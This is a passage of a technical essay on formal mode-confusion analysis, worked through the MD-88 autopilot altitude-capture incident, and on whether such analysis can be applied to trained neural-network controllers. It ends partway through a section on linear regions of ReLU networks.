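# Whether learned controllers have modes that mode-confusion analysis can use

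## How divergence analysis finds mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system expects the behaviour of one mode while the system is in another. A mode is one of the ways a system can behave. An autopilot, for instance, may climb at a fixed rate in one mode and hold a level altitude in another, and the same turn of a dial can have different effects in each. The best-known cases come from airliner cockpits, but researchers have also found the potential for mode confusion in medical pumps, wheelchairs and telephones. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in their 2013 review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, that an operator who has lost track of the mode may do something inappropriate or leave out something necessary.

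Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have looked for mode confusion by describing the machine's mode logic and the operator's expectations in the same notation, then having a program search for sequences of events after which the two disagree. This search, called divergence analysis, was developed for autopilots whose modes engineers had named and programmed. Many newer controllers are neural networks that engineers train instead, and a trained network may have no declared modes. Whether divergence analysis can be used on such a controller depends on what the analysis requires of the machine. These requirements are easiest to see in an autopilot incident that several of the early papers analyze.

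### The kill-the-capture case

The incident was one of five altitude deviations that occurred when NASA researchers had 22 airline crews fly lifelike simulated trips lasting two hours. The crews used simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88, a later version of the same aircraft with a more automated cockpit. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described the incident in 1995, and Rushby (2002) retold it and built his analysis on it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. The extra automation did not obviously help crews. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, a simulator comparison of the same two types, reported mostly small differences in performance, and those that did appear favoured the DC-9.

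The autopilot's "pitch mode" has four settings that matter here. In VERT SPD (vertical speed), the aircraft climbs at the rate set on a dial. In IAS (indicated air speed), it climbs at whatever rate holds the airspeed set on another dial. In ALT HLD (altitude hold), it stays level. In ALT CAP (altitude capture), it follows a smooth curve from a climb to level flight at the chosen altitude. The pilot can also arm the altitude capture, which sets the autopilot to stop the climb at the altitude shown in a window on the control panel. With the capture unarmed, an aircraft in VERT SPD or IAS keeps climbing. The incident depends on the difference between arming the capture and the confusingly similar ALT CAP, a pitch mode that the autopilot enters by itself when the aircraft gets close to the target altitude. On entering ALT CAP, the autopilot disarms the capture.

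After a missed approach, the crew levelled at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the capture, and selected VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute. He pressed the IAS button as the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, with the capture still armed. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically switched to ALT CAP, and the armed-mode window on the mode display went from "ALT" to blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot from ALT CAP to VERT SPD, with nothing armed to stop the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the ALT HLD button, switched off the autothrottle and levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the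 altitude warning sounding.

According to an undated slide, *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the captain wanted a less abrupt level-off, a motive that Rushby leaves out. In this account, he looked at the altimeter and the mode display before he reached for the wheel, and the mode changed while his hand was moving. A tenth of a second was too little time for him to check again.

The capture had armed and then disarmed itself, as designed, a moment before the pilot touched the wheel. His remark, "It didn't arm," is what a pilot would conclude if he believed that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Psychologists call a set of expectations like this a mental model. An automation surprise is any case in which the system behaves differently from what the operator's mental model predicts, and mode confusion is one common source of such surprises.

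### Two state machines on one list of events

A state machine describes a system by listing the states it can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Rushby proposed writing both the autopilot and the mental model as state machines, feeding them the same events, and checking whether their states ever stop matching. If the number of states is finite, a program can try every possible order of events, a method called model checking. Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a model checker from David Dill's group at Stanford University.

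His autopilot has only two variables. `pitch_mode` takes one of the four values above, and `capture_armed` is true or false. A pilot might plausibly believe that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, that the capture determines whether the climb has a limit, and that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that limit or the pilot disarms it. The mental model needs only one true-or-false variable, `ideal_capture`, to record this. Six rules change the variables: one for each of the three pitch modes a pilot can select, one for the button that arms the capture, and two for the aircraft's progress.

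| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the mental model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot selects IAS, VERT SPD or ALT HLD (three rules) | `pitch_mode` takes that value | none |
| Pilot presses the ALT capture button | `capture_armed` flips | `ideal_capture` flips |
| Aircraft gets near the set altitude | if the capture is armed, `pitch_mode` becomes ALT CAP and the capture disarms | none |
| Aircraft arrives at the set altitude | if the mode is ALT CAP or the capture is armed, `pitch_mode` becomes ALT HLD and the capture disarms | `ideal_capture` becomes false |

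The mental model has no ALT CAP in it, so it plainly differs from the machine. That alone is harmless. A pilot may know about ALT CAP and regard it as the means by which the autopilot does what the capture promised, and a good mental model leaves out details of that kind. What matters is whether the pilot is ever wrong about something he relies on. Rushby put this into a single condition, an invariant, which should hold in every state the two machines can reach:

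`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = ALT CAP)`

The real autopilot is set to level off when the capture is armed or the aircraft is already flying the capture curve, and the right-hand side covers both situations. The pilot should believe the climb will stop in exactly those situations.

Murφ begins at the starting state, fires every rule that can fire, and does the same from each new state it reaches, checking the condition as it goes. It stops when the condition fails or no new states are left. Here it stopped after three events.

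| Event | `pitch_mode` | `capture_armed` | `ideal_capture` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | VERT SPD | false | false |
| Pilot presses the ALT capture button | VERT SPD | true | true |
| Aircraft gets near the set altitude | ALT CAP | false | true |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | false | true |

In the third row the condition still holds, because ALT CAP will level the aircraft off. In the last row the pilot still believes the climb has a limit, but it no longer does. This sequence is the simulator incident reduced to its essentials, and the search found it in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II.

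Rushby deliberately left the rules loose enough to allow impossible sequences, such as the aircraft arriving at an altitude and then getting near it, or getting near it several times in a row. These extra sequences can't hide a problem because the condition is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, and adding behaviours to a model can only add chances for the bad thing to occur. If the loose model passes, a stricter one would too. The loose model does occasionally produce a false alarm, which the analyst removes by adding detail.

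### What the repairs exposed

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Palmer had already found the flaw by hand. Leveson's list of design features that tend to mislead operators includes "indirect" mode changes, which happen without any input from the operator. The automatic switch to ALT CAP is one of these. Their fix keeps the capture armed throughout ALT CAP and disarms it only when the pitch mode becomes ALT HLD. ALT CAP is then just a way of flying the last few hundred feet, and the pilot's instruction to stop at 5,000 feet stays in effect until the aircraft gets there.

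Rushby translated the repair into his own rules and ran the search again. It found another divergence, this time after two events. The pilot arms the capture and then selects ALT HLD, perhaps to stay level for a while on the way up. Entering ALT HLD disarms the capture in the repaired autopilot, but the capture stays armed in the mental model. The repair had introduced this problem, and Rushby found it in Leveson and Palmer's own specification as well. He chose to let ALT HLD suspend the capture without disarming it, so that the capture would take effect again once the pilot resumed the climb.

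A third run produced another failure. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude and enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The capture is now off in the mental model, and `capture_armed` is false in the autopilot too, but the pitch mode is still ALT CAP and the aircraft keeps levelling off. Rushby saw no obviously best fix, so for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP.

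With that change the search finished without an error. It found 7 states and fired 41 rules in 0.23 seconds. These counts can be checked by hand. The three variables have sixteen combinations of values, but only seven occur in the final design. The modes VERT SPD, IAS and ALT HLD can each occur with the capture armed or unarmed, which makes six states, and ALT CAP occurs only with it armed. Six rules fire in each state except ALT CAP, where the capture button does nothing and only five fire, so the total is 41. In all seven states `ideal_capture` agrees with the autopilot.

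So far the pilot has had a simplified mental model but a perfect memory. Rushby also modeled a pilot who forgets, by adding a rule named "whoops" that can flip `ideal_capture` at any moment. The condition then failed in many places. He next added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot check it and correct her belief before every action. He also relaxed the condition so that belief and autopilot had to agree only immediately after the pilot acted, since that is when she needs to predict what her action will do. With these changes, the search found no errors. The final design is therefore free of this surprise as long as the pilot either watches the light or doesn't forget.

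None of the analyses took more than a quarter of a second or involved more than 14 states. However, Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real autopilot. For example, a button arms the capture in his model, whereas in the incident, setting the altitude window armed it. He also knew what he was looking for when he chose the mental model. *Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) gives some independent support. Palmer built his own rule-based model of pilot, autopilot and aircraft, and it failed on the same sequence of human and machine events that the simulator had recorded. But Palmer also knew the incident, since he was the one who originally described it.

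The failures found after the repairs are better evidence because nobody had planted them, but the problem with pressing the button twice depends on Rushby's decision to make the button a toggle. Leveson and Palmer's version has a push-pull button and avoids that exact problem, though Rushby suspected that something similar must arise there too. The ALT HLD failure does not depend on the toggle. Two experienced people had examined that design by hand and had not reported the failure, although they warned that their repair might disturb other things the designers wanted.

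### Degani and Heymann's composite model

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a closely related method at about the same time. They too write a machine model and a user model as state machines driven by the same events. They then combine the two into one composite machine, in which each state pairs the machine's actual state with its state according to the user model. The analyst starts from the initial pair, applies each event to both halves, and inspects every pair that can occur.

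To define disagreement, the analyst sorts the machine's states into groups that the user must be able to tell apart, which Bolton and colleagues call specification classes. The MD-88 climb could have two classes, one in which the aircraft will level off at the set altitude and one in which it will not. The user doesn't need to know which internal state the autopilot is in, as long as they have the right class. Three kinds of pair then count as faults.

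- In an error state, the machine is in one class and the user model is in another.
- In a blocking state, an event available to the user would move the machine to a different class, and the user model contains no such change.
- In an augmenting state, the user model contains a change of class that the machine will not in fact make.

In the original MD-88 design, the user model and the machine still agree in ALT CAP. But the pair is a blocking state, because selecting VERT SPD would cancel the level-off and the user model does not show this. The captain was in this state for a tenth of a second before turning the wheel, which led to an error state where the user model has "will level off" but the machine will not level off. Rushby's condition fails only at the error state, while Degani and Heymann's labels also identify the blocking state before it.

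A telephone is a clearer example of an augmenting state. Jan Bredereke analysed a phone with call waiting, whose user has learned that any caller can be put on hold. Some phones don't let the user put an emergency number on hold. A user who puts one caller on hold to ring for help then can't put the emergency operator on hold to pass the operator's advice back to that caller. Bredereke used a different method, which models what users know about achieving their goals, but in Degani and Heymann's terms the user model contains a transition that the phone doesn't have.

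Heymann and Degani also showed how to derive a user model from the machine model, by merging states within each class for as long as this causes no inconsistency. The result is a smaller model that a user could safely work with, and it also specifies what the display has to show. Combéfis and Pecheur later automated a version of this method that needs no specification classes. Work of this kind has continued. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applies formal models to two fatal crashes in which the crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic flight-control function.

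### What the method takes as given

Both versions begin with a machine model that has finitely many states, or few enough for a program to search. Searches over tens of millions of states were already routine when Rushby wrote, and symbolic methods, which process large sets of states at once, can often handle many more. But each added variable multiplies the number of states, and Bolton and colleagues name this "state explosion" as one of the main obstacles to model checking. Continuous variables are harder still. By their account, the techniques of 2013 could handle about half a dozen, and only some mode-confusion studies had modeled the aircraft's motion at all. Most analysts avoid the difficulty through abstraction. Rushby's model, for example, leaves out the altitude itself and includes only the events of nearing an altitude and reaching it.

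The machine model must also match the real machine. Otherwise, the search may report problems that the real system doesn't have, or miss ones that it does. For an autopilot, the analyst can consult the specification, because the designers wrote down the mode logic before it was built.

The analysis also needs a mental model, which no one can observe directly in a pilot. Rushby answers that the analysis is meant to refute a design, not to describe a mind, so it only has to show that the machine violates some expectation that a reasonable operator, or a reader of the training manual, could hold. That is fair, but if the analysis finds no mismatch, the result holds only for the mental model the analyst tried. Pilots' understanding varies a good deal. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected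 behaviours of cockpit automation, and the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% depending on the scenario. The psychologist Donald Norman has objected more broadly that real mental models are incomplete, unstable, without firm boundaries and hard for their owners to "run". A state machine has none of these properties. Some researchers have tried to model real users more closely by using questionnaires or, as Denis Javaux did, by starting with complete knowledge and letting the parts that pilots seldom use decay.

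The two models must also share their events, or the analyst could not compare them. Each row of the rule table is one event, with a column for the autopilot and a column for the pilot. The pilot need not notice every event, and getting near the altitude changes nothing in the mental model. But the analyst needs a list of events, each of which either happens or doesn't. A button press already meets that requirement. "Near" is a threshold on a continuous quantity, and it became an event because the autopilot's designers set a point at which the autopilot switches modes.

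Finally, the analyst must be able to ignore what happens inside a mode. Rushby models the changes between modes and leaves out how the aircraft flies in each of them, including the curve it follows in ALT CAP. This works because a mode's name has a dependable meaning. In ALT HLD the aircraft holds its altitude, and other engineers have other methods to ensure that it does. Definitions of "mode" differ on how much of that meaning must come from a designer's declaration and how much from the behaviour alone.

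### What a learned controller is

A learned controller, or policy, is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. One trained for the MD-88's climb might take the altitude, vertical speed, airspeed and cleared altitude as numbers and return an elevator setting and a throttle setting. It does this many times a second. Each action affects how the aircraft moves, and the sensors then produce the next observation, so the controller and aircraft form a closed loop.

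The function is usually a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the shape of the network and a training procedure sets the weights. In reinforcement learning the procedure adjusts them to raise a score, such as a reward for staying close to the cleared altitude. In imitation learning it adjusts them to bring the network's actions closer to those of a human or of another controller. With the weights written as θ, the whole controller at time *t* is

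*a*ₜ = π_θ(*o*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ is the observation and *a*ₜ the action. Some policies put out a probability for each possible action and then draw one at random, so that the same observation can lead to different actions on different occasions.

A policy of this form has no memory, and whatever it does depends on the present observation alone. Other policies carry a list of numbers *h* forward from one step to the next:

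*h*ₜ = *f*_θ(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = *g*_θ(*h*ₜ)

Here the network updates *h* from its previous value and the new observation, then computes the action from the updated *h*. A controller with memory can respond differently to the same altitude and speed depending on what came before, much as the MD-88 autopilot does at 4,900 feet depending on whether its capture is armed. An engineer stored that difference in the autopilot as a variable named `capture_armed`, whereas in the network it is spread over the numbers in *h*, which are learned in training and have no labels.

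## Whether a mode must be declared or can be defined by behaviour

An analyst who opens a trained network will not find a variable like `pitch_mode` in it. From this fact there is a short argument that divergence analysis does not apply to learned controllers at all:

1. Divergence analysis compares the mode changes of a machine with the mode changes its operator expects.
2. A neural policy has no list of modes, no logic that switches between them, and no specification from which an analyst could write either down.
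3. The machine's side of the comparison is therefore empty, and the analysis has nothing to work on.

Work on software safety supports parts of the second premise, although it concerns safety assurance in general and not mode confusion. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists "lack of specification" as one of two main obstacles to assuring learned software. It gives the case of a pedestrian detector, which engineers train on examples because what counts as a pedestrian is so hard to specify. But ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) adds that a neural network's code is not comparable to ordinary code, and that engineers typically can't break the requirements for such applications down into low-level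 ones. An engineer can trace the line of autopilot code that disarms the capture back to a sentence in the specification, but can't do the same for a weight in a network.

A learned controller can still have a partial specification. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to write concrete safety requirements and test the learned component against them. Developers often leave requirements implicit in the training data, but the guidance rules this out because the data contain little information about rare events such as accidents. For a learned climb controller, one requirement would be that the aircraft must not climb through its cleared altitude. That requirement doesn't mention modes, but it determines which differences in behaviour matter. The network lacks a specification of how it gets from one way of behaving to another.

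The first premise matters more, because the argument only works if mode changes exist solely where a designer has declared modes.

### Declared modes and behavioural modes

Safety engineers were still arguing about the word "mode" in May 2026. In *The States and Modes debate*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2026) called its use for autopilots "architecturally clear" and pointed out that the flight crew's operating manual uses it in the technical description of the aircraft. His opponent, Chambers (2026), thought that what the industry calls a mode is structurally identical to a state. But Chambers also wanted standards bodies to define both as "design entities", which are separately named parts of a design that differ from the other parts in structure and function. By that definition, a trained network has no modes, because nobody has named any.

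*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) gives an older definition that does not depend on the designer. It defines a mode as the system's "manner of behavior". A machine may have several modes and is in one at a time, and a machine with many components has a set of modes for each. The paper traces mode problems to three difficulties: operators misidentify the current mode, don't understand how it behaves, or can't predict what the next mode change will bring. An operator could have all three difficulties with a mode that has no name.

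By 1999 Degani and his co-authors had redefined a mode as a machine configuration that corresponds to a unique behaviour, which made the definition depend on the machine's internals again. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, removed that dependence. They reasoned that the user of a running system can't see its internal state, so a definition meant to solve the user's problems should refer only to events the user could in principle observe. They call everything a system could do or refuse to do after a given history of events its potential future behaviour. Two histories lead to the same state if they leave the same potential future behaviour, even if the system's internals differ.

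A mode, in their definition, is also a potential future behaviour, but only after the analyst has removed the distinctions that don't matter for safety. Their example is a robotic wheelchair about to turn its wheels to 30 or 35 degrees. These are two states because the wheelchair will move differently, but they belong to one mode if both angles are equivalent for avoiding obstacles.

Behaviour can also reveal modes that the designers didn't have in mind. Combéfis (2013), in *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, wrote a program that merges a machine's states when the user doesn't need to tell them apart. One of his test cases was a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, which its designers had divided into three modes: low, medium and high. The program found five. It kept high and medium as one mode each but split low into three, because low's three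 internal states differ in ways the driver has to know about. So even for a designed machine, the declared modes can be too coarse to keep the user from being surprised.

### Failures refinement

Bredereke and Lankenau's fuller treatment, *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (2004), opens with a small example in which a machine has four modes and the user's mental model of it has three. Both accept the inputs a and b and respond to each with x, y or z.

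| Inputs | Machine's outputs | Outputs the user expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, a, a, a | x, y, z, x | x, y, z, x |
| a, b, a, a | x, y, z, z | x, y, z, x |

After the first a, inputs a and b both produce the output y, and the user believes that both lead to the same mode. In the machine, b leads to a fourth mode that the mental model lacks. The mental model therefore stops matching the machine at the second input. The third output is z in either case, so the user notices nothing until the fourth input, when the machine outputs z instead of x. The MD-88 captain had a similar delay between turning the wheel and passing 5,000 feet.

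To detect this automatically, Bredereke and Lankenau describe both sides in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems that take part in events. They then compare the two sides in three steps, using a relation called failures refinement.

First, the analyst collects all the traces of the machine and of the mental model. A trace is a sequence of events that the machine or model can perform, where both inputs and outputs count as events. One trace of the machine above is a, x, b, y, a, z, a, z. The mental model doesn't have this trace because its version ends in x instead of z.

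After a given trace, a system may refuse, or block, some events. A trace together with a set of events that the system may block after it is called a failure, a technical term that doesn't imply a breakdown. After the trace a, x, b, y, a, z, a, the machine blocks x. In the mental model, x can't be blocked at that point because it is the only output that can follow.

Finally, the analyst checks two inclusions:

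traces(machine) ⊆ traces(mental model)

failures(machine) ⊆ failures(mental model)

If both inclusions hold, the machine refines the mental model, meaning it does nothing the user thinks impossible and refuses nothing the user thinks it is certain to accept. If either fails, the user can be surprised. By this definition, a mode confusion is a failure of refinement between the safety-relevant versions of the machine and the mental model. In the example, both inclusions fail.

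The example of a telephone shows why checking the traces is not enough. After dialling, the user expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone but doesn't know which. A phone that goes silent passes the first check, because it produces no trace that the user had ruled out, but it fails the second, because it refuses both tones at once and the mental model doesn't allow that. A phone that gives the engaged tone passes both checks, since the user expected one tone or the other.

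Bredereke and Lankenau require the inclusions to hold in one direction only, whereas Rushby, Degani and Heymann, and the other authors in their review who use model checkers require the two models to be equivalent. Under failures refinement, a mental model may be vaguer than the machine, provided that the user, in their words, "knows that he/she does not know". Bredereke and Lankenau suspect that others required equivalence because most model checkers couldn't test anything weaker. The weaker relation suits learned controllers better, because no operator will have an exact model of a neural network, but some might have a vague model that is correct.

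### Four causes of confusion

What the user compares with expectation is the machine as perceived, so the user's senses are part of the model too. Each ingredient of the comparison can go wrong, and this gives four causes of mode confusion:

- The user has incorrect knowledge of the machine or its surroundings.
- The user knows the machine but leaves out something safety-relevant when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand.
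- The user fails to perceive an event or perceives it too late.
- The user has a correct simplified model but makes a mistake in following it, through a lapse of memory or a misapplied rule.

Bredereke and Lankenau tested this on Rolland, a powered wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself and then returns to its original heading. Lankenau served as the user because he had driven it a lot and could write his expectations directly in CSP. They found three confusions. He wrongly believed that the wheels straightened whenever the wheelchair stood still. He couldn't see obstacles behind his shoulder, so when the back of the wheelchair swung out towards one in a curve, Rolland seemed to brake for no reason. Some of his senses were also slower than others, so he could give a second command before feeling the effect of the first. The first confusion is a case of incorrect knowledge, and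 the other two are cases of incorrect observation.

FDR, the program they used for the comparison, found the problems with the wheels and the slow senses. Neither of them had known about these problems, although Lankenau knew the wheelchair well. This is decent evidence for the method, but it comes from one expert user who was also an author. They then removed the wheel and vision problems from the analysis by correcting the mental model, not the wheelchair. The final search, over roughly 100,000 states, found no further confusions for that user.

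Rolland had no requirements document, so Bredereke and Lankenau worked one out from the source code. They wrote down the mental model first so that the code wouldn't influence it. The mental model had four parts (halting, user control, avoiding, and steering back), while the software was a loop that read the sensors, chose a routine and set the motors. The comparison therefore worked without an existing specification and without a match between the user's modes and the program's structure, which answers much of the argument against applying the analysis to learned controllers. But Bredereke and Lankenau had source code that a person could read. For a neural policy, the analyst has to recover the machine's side of the comparison from the weights or the behaviour, and the definition of a mode doesn't provide a method for doing that.

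### Almost every state has a different future

At 4,000 feet, a learned climb controller will give a slightly different elevator command when the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute than at 2,001. The aircraft's later behaviour also differs slightly, so without any abstraction these count as two states. The same is true of nearly every other pair of readings. In work on user interfaces in the 1990s, Gavin Doherty found that some sequence of inputs can distinguish almost any two states, so any treatment of modes must begin by discarding differences that don't matter to the user.

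One way to discard them is to divide the continuous world into a finite number of pieces. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites an early success by Sun and colleagues, who used this method to verify a simulated drone with a laser scanner and a neural controller, assuming that the drone's motion was linear. But the survey calls the assumption that a discrete model can represent the surroundings faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and state explosion is a problem here too.

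Another way is to group states by how alike their futures are. Two states are bisimilar if they behave exactly alike now and at every later step. Bisimilarity sorts states into distinct classes, but small changes to the system can alter those classes. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) study systems that move between states with fixed probabilities, and point out that an arbitrarily small change in one probability can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar. Measurements of a trained policy's behaviour have errors much larger than that.

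A tolerance, though the natural remedy, does not sort speeds into separate classes. Suppose two speeds count as the same if they differ by no more than 0.5. Then 20.4 is the same as both 20.0 and 20.8, but 20.0 and 20.8 are not the same as each other. If 20.4 shares a mode with both, all three speeds must be in one mode, even though 20.0 and 20.8 differ by more than the tolerance. If the analyst allows this, the same reasoning adds 21.2, then 21.6, and eventually puts every speed in one mode.

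In mathematical terms, sameness within a tolerance is not transitive, and only a transitive relation can divide things into separate classes. *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) establishes the same result for a relation that control engineers use to compare systems with their finite abstractions. A tolerance relation can be forced to be transitive, but Spork and colleagues show that the forced relations can separate systems that behave exactly alike, and that their tolerances don't add up as expected. For several of these relations, deciding whether two systems are related is NP-complete, so the computing time is likely to grow steeply with the size of the system.

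Something similar can happen without continuous quantities. Combéfis gives an example with three states in which a user may safely treat the first and second as one, or the second and third as one, but not all three. Two analysts could therefore derive different modes from the same machine and both be correct.

Bredereke and Lankenau avoided the trouble by sorting Rolland's speed commands, which ran from −42 to 84 centimetres per second, into three fixed bands: standing still, slow and fast. In the 2002 version, anything above 80 counts as fast, so 81.5 and 82 are in the same band. Each speed falls into exactly one band. However, 79.9 and 80.1 get different names for almost identical behaviour, so a border is arbitrary unless something that matters changes there.

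For this reason it helps to define classes by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aircraft will level off at the cleared altitude. Two states belong to the same class if every question on the analyst's list has the same answer for both, so the classes never overlap. A person still has to write the list, so the behavioural definition still relies on some declaration. But the list concerns the task rather than the controller's internal workings, and it can come from written safety requirements. The boundaries between classes remain unknown. No one has a formula for the set of altitudes and speeds from which a trained network will overshoot, so the analyst has to estimate that set or prove something about it.

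### The operator who expects anything

Failures refinement also has a loophole. A pilot who believes that the autopilot may do anything, or refuse to do anything, at any moment is never confused by its definition. That mental model includes the traces and failures of every possible autopilot, so nothing the autopilot does can surprise the pilot, but the pilot also couldn't use the autopilot for anything. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that very loose mental models overload the user, who has to keep track of many possible outcomes, and they recommend making machines as deterministic as possible. But they treat the overload as a risk of mistakes in following the model and don't count the model itself as faulty.

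Combéfis closes part of the loophole by also requiring that the mental model be good enough to operate the machine. He separates commands, which the user gives, from observations, which the machine produces. A mental model allows what he calls full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of events that the machine and the model have in common:

commands(machine) = commands(mental model)

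observations(machine) ⊆ observations(mental model)

The user must know exactly which commands will work and must expect every observation that could occur. Expecting observations that cannot occur does no harm. A pilot who assumes that every command works fails the first condition as soon as the machine rejects one.

The second condition is still lenient. In one of Combéfis's examples, a machine produces one of two signals, once, and then stops. A mental model with a single state, in which either signal may occur at any time and any number of times, allows full control of this machine. This leniency is a particular problem for learned controllers. A network computes an action from whatever numbers it receives, so it normally rejects no commands, and the first condition is satisfied automatically. That leaves only the second condition, on observations, to test a pilot's mental model, and a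 pilot who believed only that the aircraft "may or may not level off" would satisfy it.

Combéfis has a stricter requirement for machines whose states each have a mode label. The label in the user's model must match the machine's label at every point. To check this with the same program, he adds one artificial command per mode, available only in that mode, so that the rule about matching commands exactly also covers modes. The vague pilot fails this check when the labels are "will level off" and "will not level off". These labels serve the same purpose as Degani and Heymann's specification classes, and they have to come from the analyst's list of questions.

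### What memory changes

A memoryless policy acts only on its current observation, so it has no internal mode for the operator to lose track of. But the policy's observation rarely matches the operator's view, and an input the operator doesn't see can have the same effect as a hidden mode. (Machine-learning papers also use "modes" to mean peaks in a policy's action probabilities, which is a separate sense of the word.)

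Combéfis gives a television decoder as a simple example of this. The channel button works if the decoder connects to the internet when switched on, and otherwise does nothing. The user cannot see whether it has connected, so no mental model can list the right commands for both cases, and full control is impossible. He repaired the design by adding a signal that the decoder is online. A learned climb controller could behave similarly if it received readings from an ice sensor that were not displayed in the cockpit. At the same altitude, speed and dial setting, the aircraft would climb briskly on one day and sluggishly on another, and the pilot would have reason to think the controller had two modes.

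The aircraft's state also reflects some of its history. A memoryless policy doesn't record that the aircraft was diving ten seconds ago, but the dive affected the speed and altitude that the policy now receives. Bredereke and Lankenau's machine model includes the physical surroundings for a related reason, since the user experiences the behaviour of the whole system. The modes that matter to an operator therefore belong to the closed loop, not to the network alone.

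A policy with memory can have a hidden internal mode as well as an unseen input. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave some patients lethal doses in the 1980s, is an example from designed machinery. In the model that Combéfis analysed, the machine takes eight seconds to switch between its X-ray beam and its electron beam. When he made the end of the switch invisible to the user, his program reported a problem after five key presses: select X-ray, go back, select electrons, go back, select X-ray. These presses can leave the machine set for either beam, depending on whether the eight seconds have passed before the last one, so an operator who sees every key press still can't tell which beam is set.

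An engineer could at least find the timer in the Therac-25, whereas a policy with memory may keep something similar in its unlabelled numbers *h*. The behavioural definition suggests an experiment. An analyst can save two values of *h*, start two simulations from the same physical state with one value in each, and feed both the same events. If one aircraft levels off at its cleared altitude and the other doesn't, the two values belong to different modes. If both level off, that is some evidence that the values belong to the same mode, but not proof, because other sequences of events might lead to different behaviour.

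The remedies also differ. If the problem comes from an input the operator can't see, the designer can display that input, as with the decoder's online signal. If it comes from *h*, someone first has to find out which values of *h* to group together, because there is no single number to connect to an indicator light.

### Four tests for a candidate mode

The argument against transfer fails logically, because the comparison needs two sets of possible futures, not declared names. In practice, though, an analyst has to extract the machine's set from a network, and even an orderly-looking grouping of the network's states may be useless for the comparison. The difficulties above suggest four tests that such a grouping should pass, though they are not an established standard in the field. The MD-88's autopilot illustrates how a grouping can pass them.

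| Test | What it requires | The MD-88 autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive | Knowing the mode tells the operator something important about later behaviour that the visible readings don't already reveal | The pitch mode and the capture together determine whether a climb will stop |
| Few | People can remember the modes, and a program can search them | Four pitch modes, with the capture armed or not |
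| Stable | Deriving the modes again, with new samples or a slightly different tolerance, gives the same result | Every reader of the specification finds the same modes |
| Of known accuracy | Someone has measured or proved how far the modes misdescribe the system | Engineers can check the autopilot against its specification |

Each of the first three is easy to pass alone. Putting all states into one mode gives the smallest and most stable set possible but predicts nothing, while treating every state as its own mode predicts perfectly but makes the list endless. Passing all four doesn't make a controller safe, since the MD-88's modes pass and the captain still went through 5,000 feet. It means only that the modes are a sound basis for divergence analysis.

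How many modes are acceptable depends on who has to use them. FDR handled about 100,000 states for Rolland, while the user's model had four main parts. According to *States and Modes* (2019), a conference paper on spacecraft, states and modes exist so that the operator can quickly assess the system's condition, and they do not benefit the system itself. A good display can also reduce the number of states the user must track. Combéfis found that the user of a microwave oven needs a mental model with eight states if the oven shows nothing, four if it shows only whether the door is open, and two if it instead shows what it is doing, because the user then has to track only the door.

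Accuracy needs the most care because small errors accumulate over a run. If a model of a policy gives the right mode 99% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is right throughout a run of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. When the search finds a divergence, the analyst therefore has to check whether the operator's expectations differ from the controller's behaviour or only from the model's.

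## Linear regions of a neural network as modes

Some trained controllers already switch between simple control laws, and an analyst can compute each law exactly from the weights. These controllers are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and in both cases its output is a linear function of its inputs. As long as the same units are on, the whole network computes a single linear function.

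The list of which units are on and which are off is an activation pattern. The observations that produce the same pattern form a linear region. (The formulas also contain a constant, so mathematicians call them affine.) Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write such a network as a sum over its regions. For a policy π with observation *o*, the sum is

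π(*o*) = Σᵣ 1ᵣ(*o*) (*W*ᵣ*o* + *b*ᵣ)

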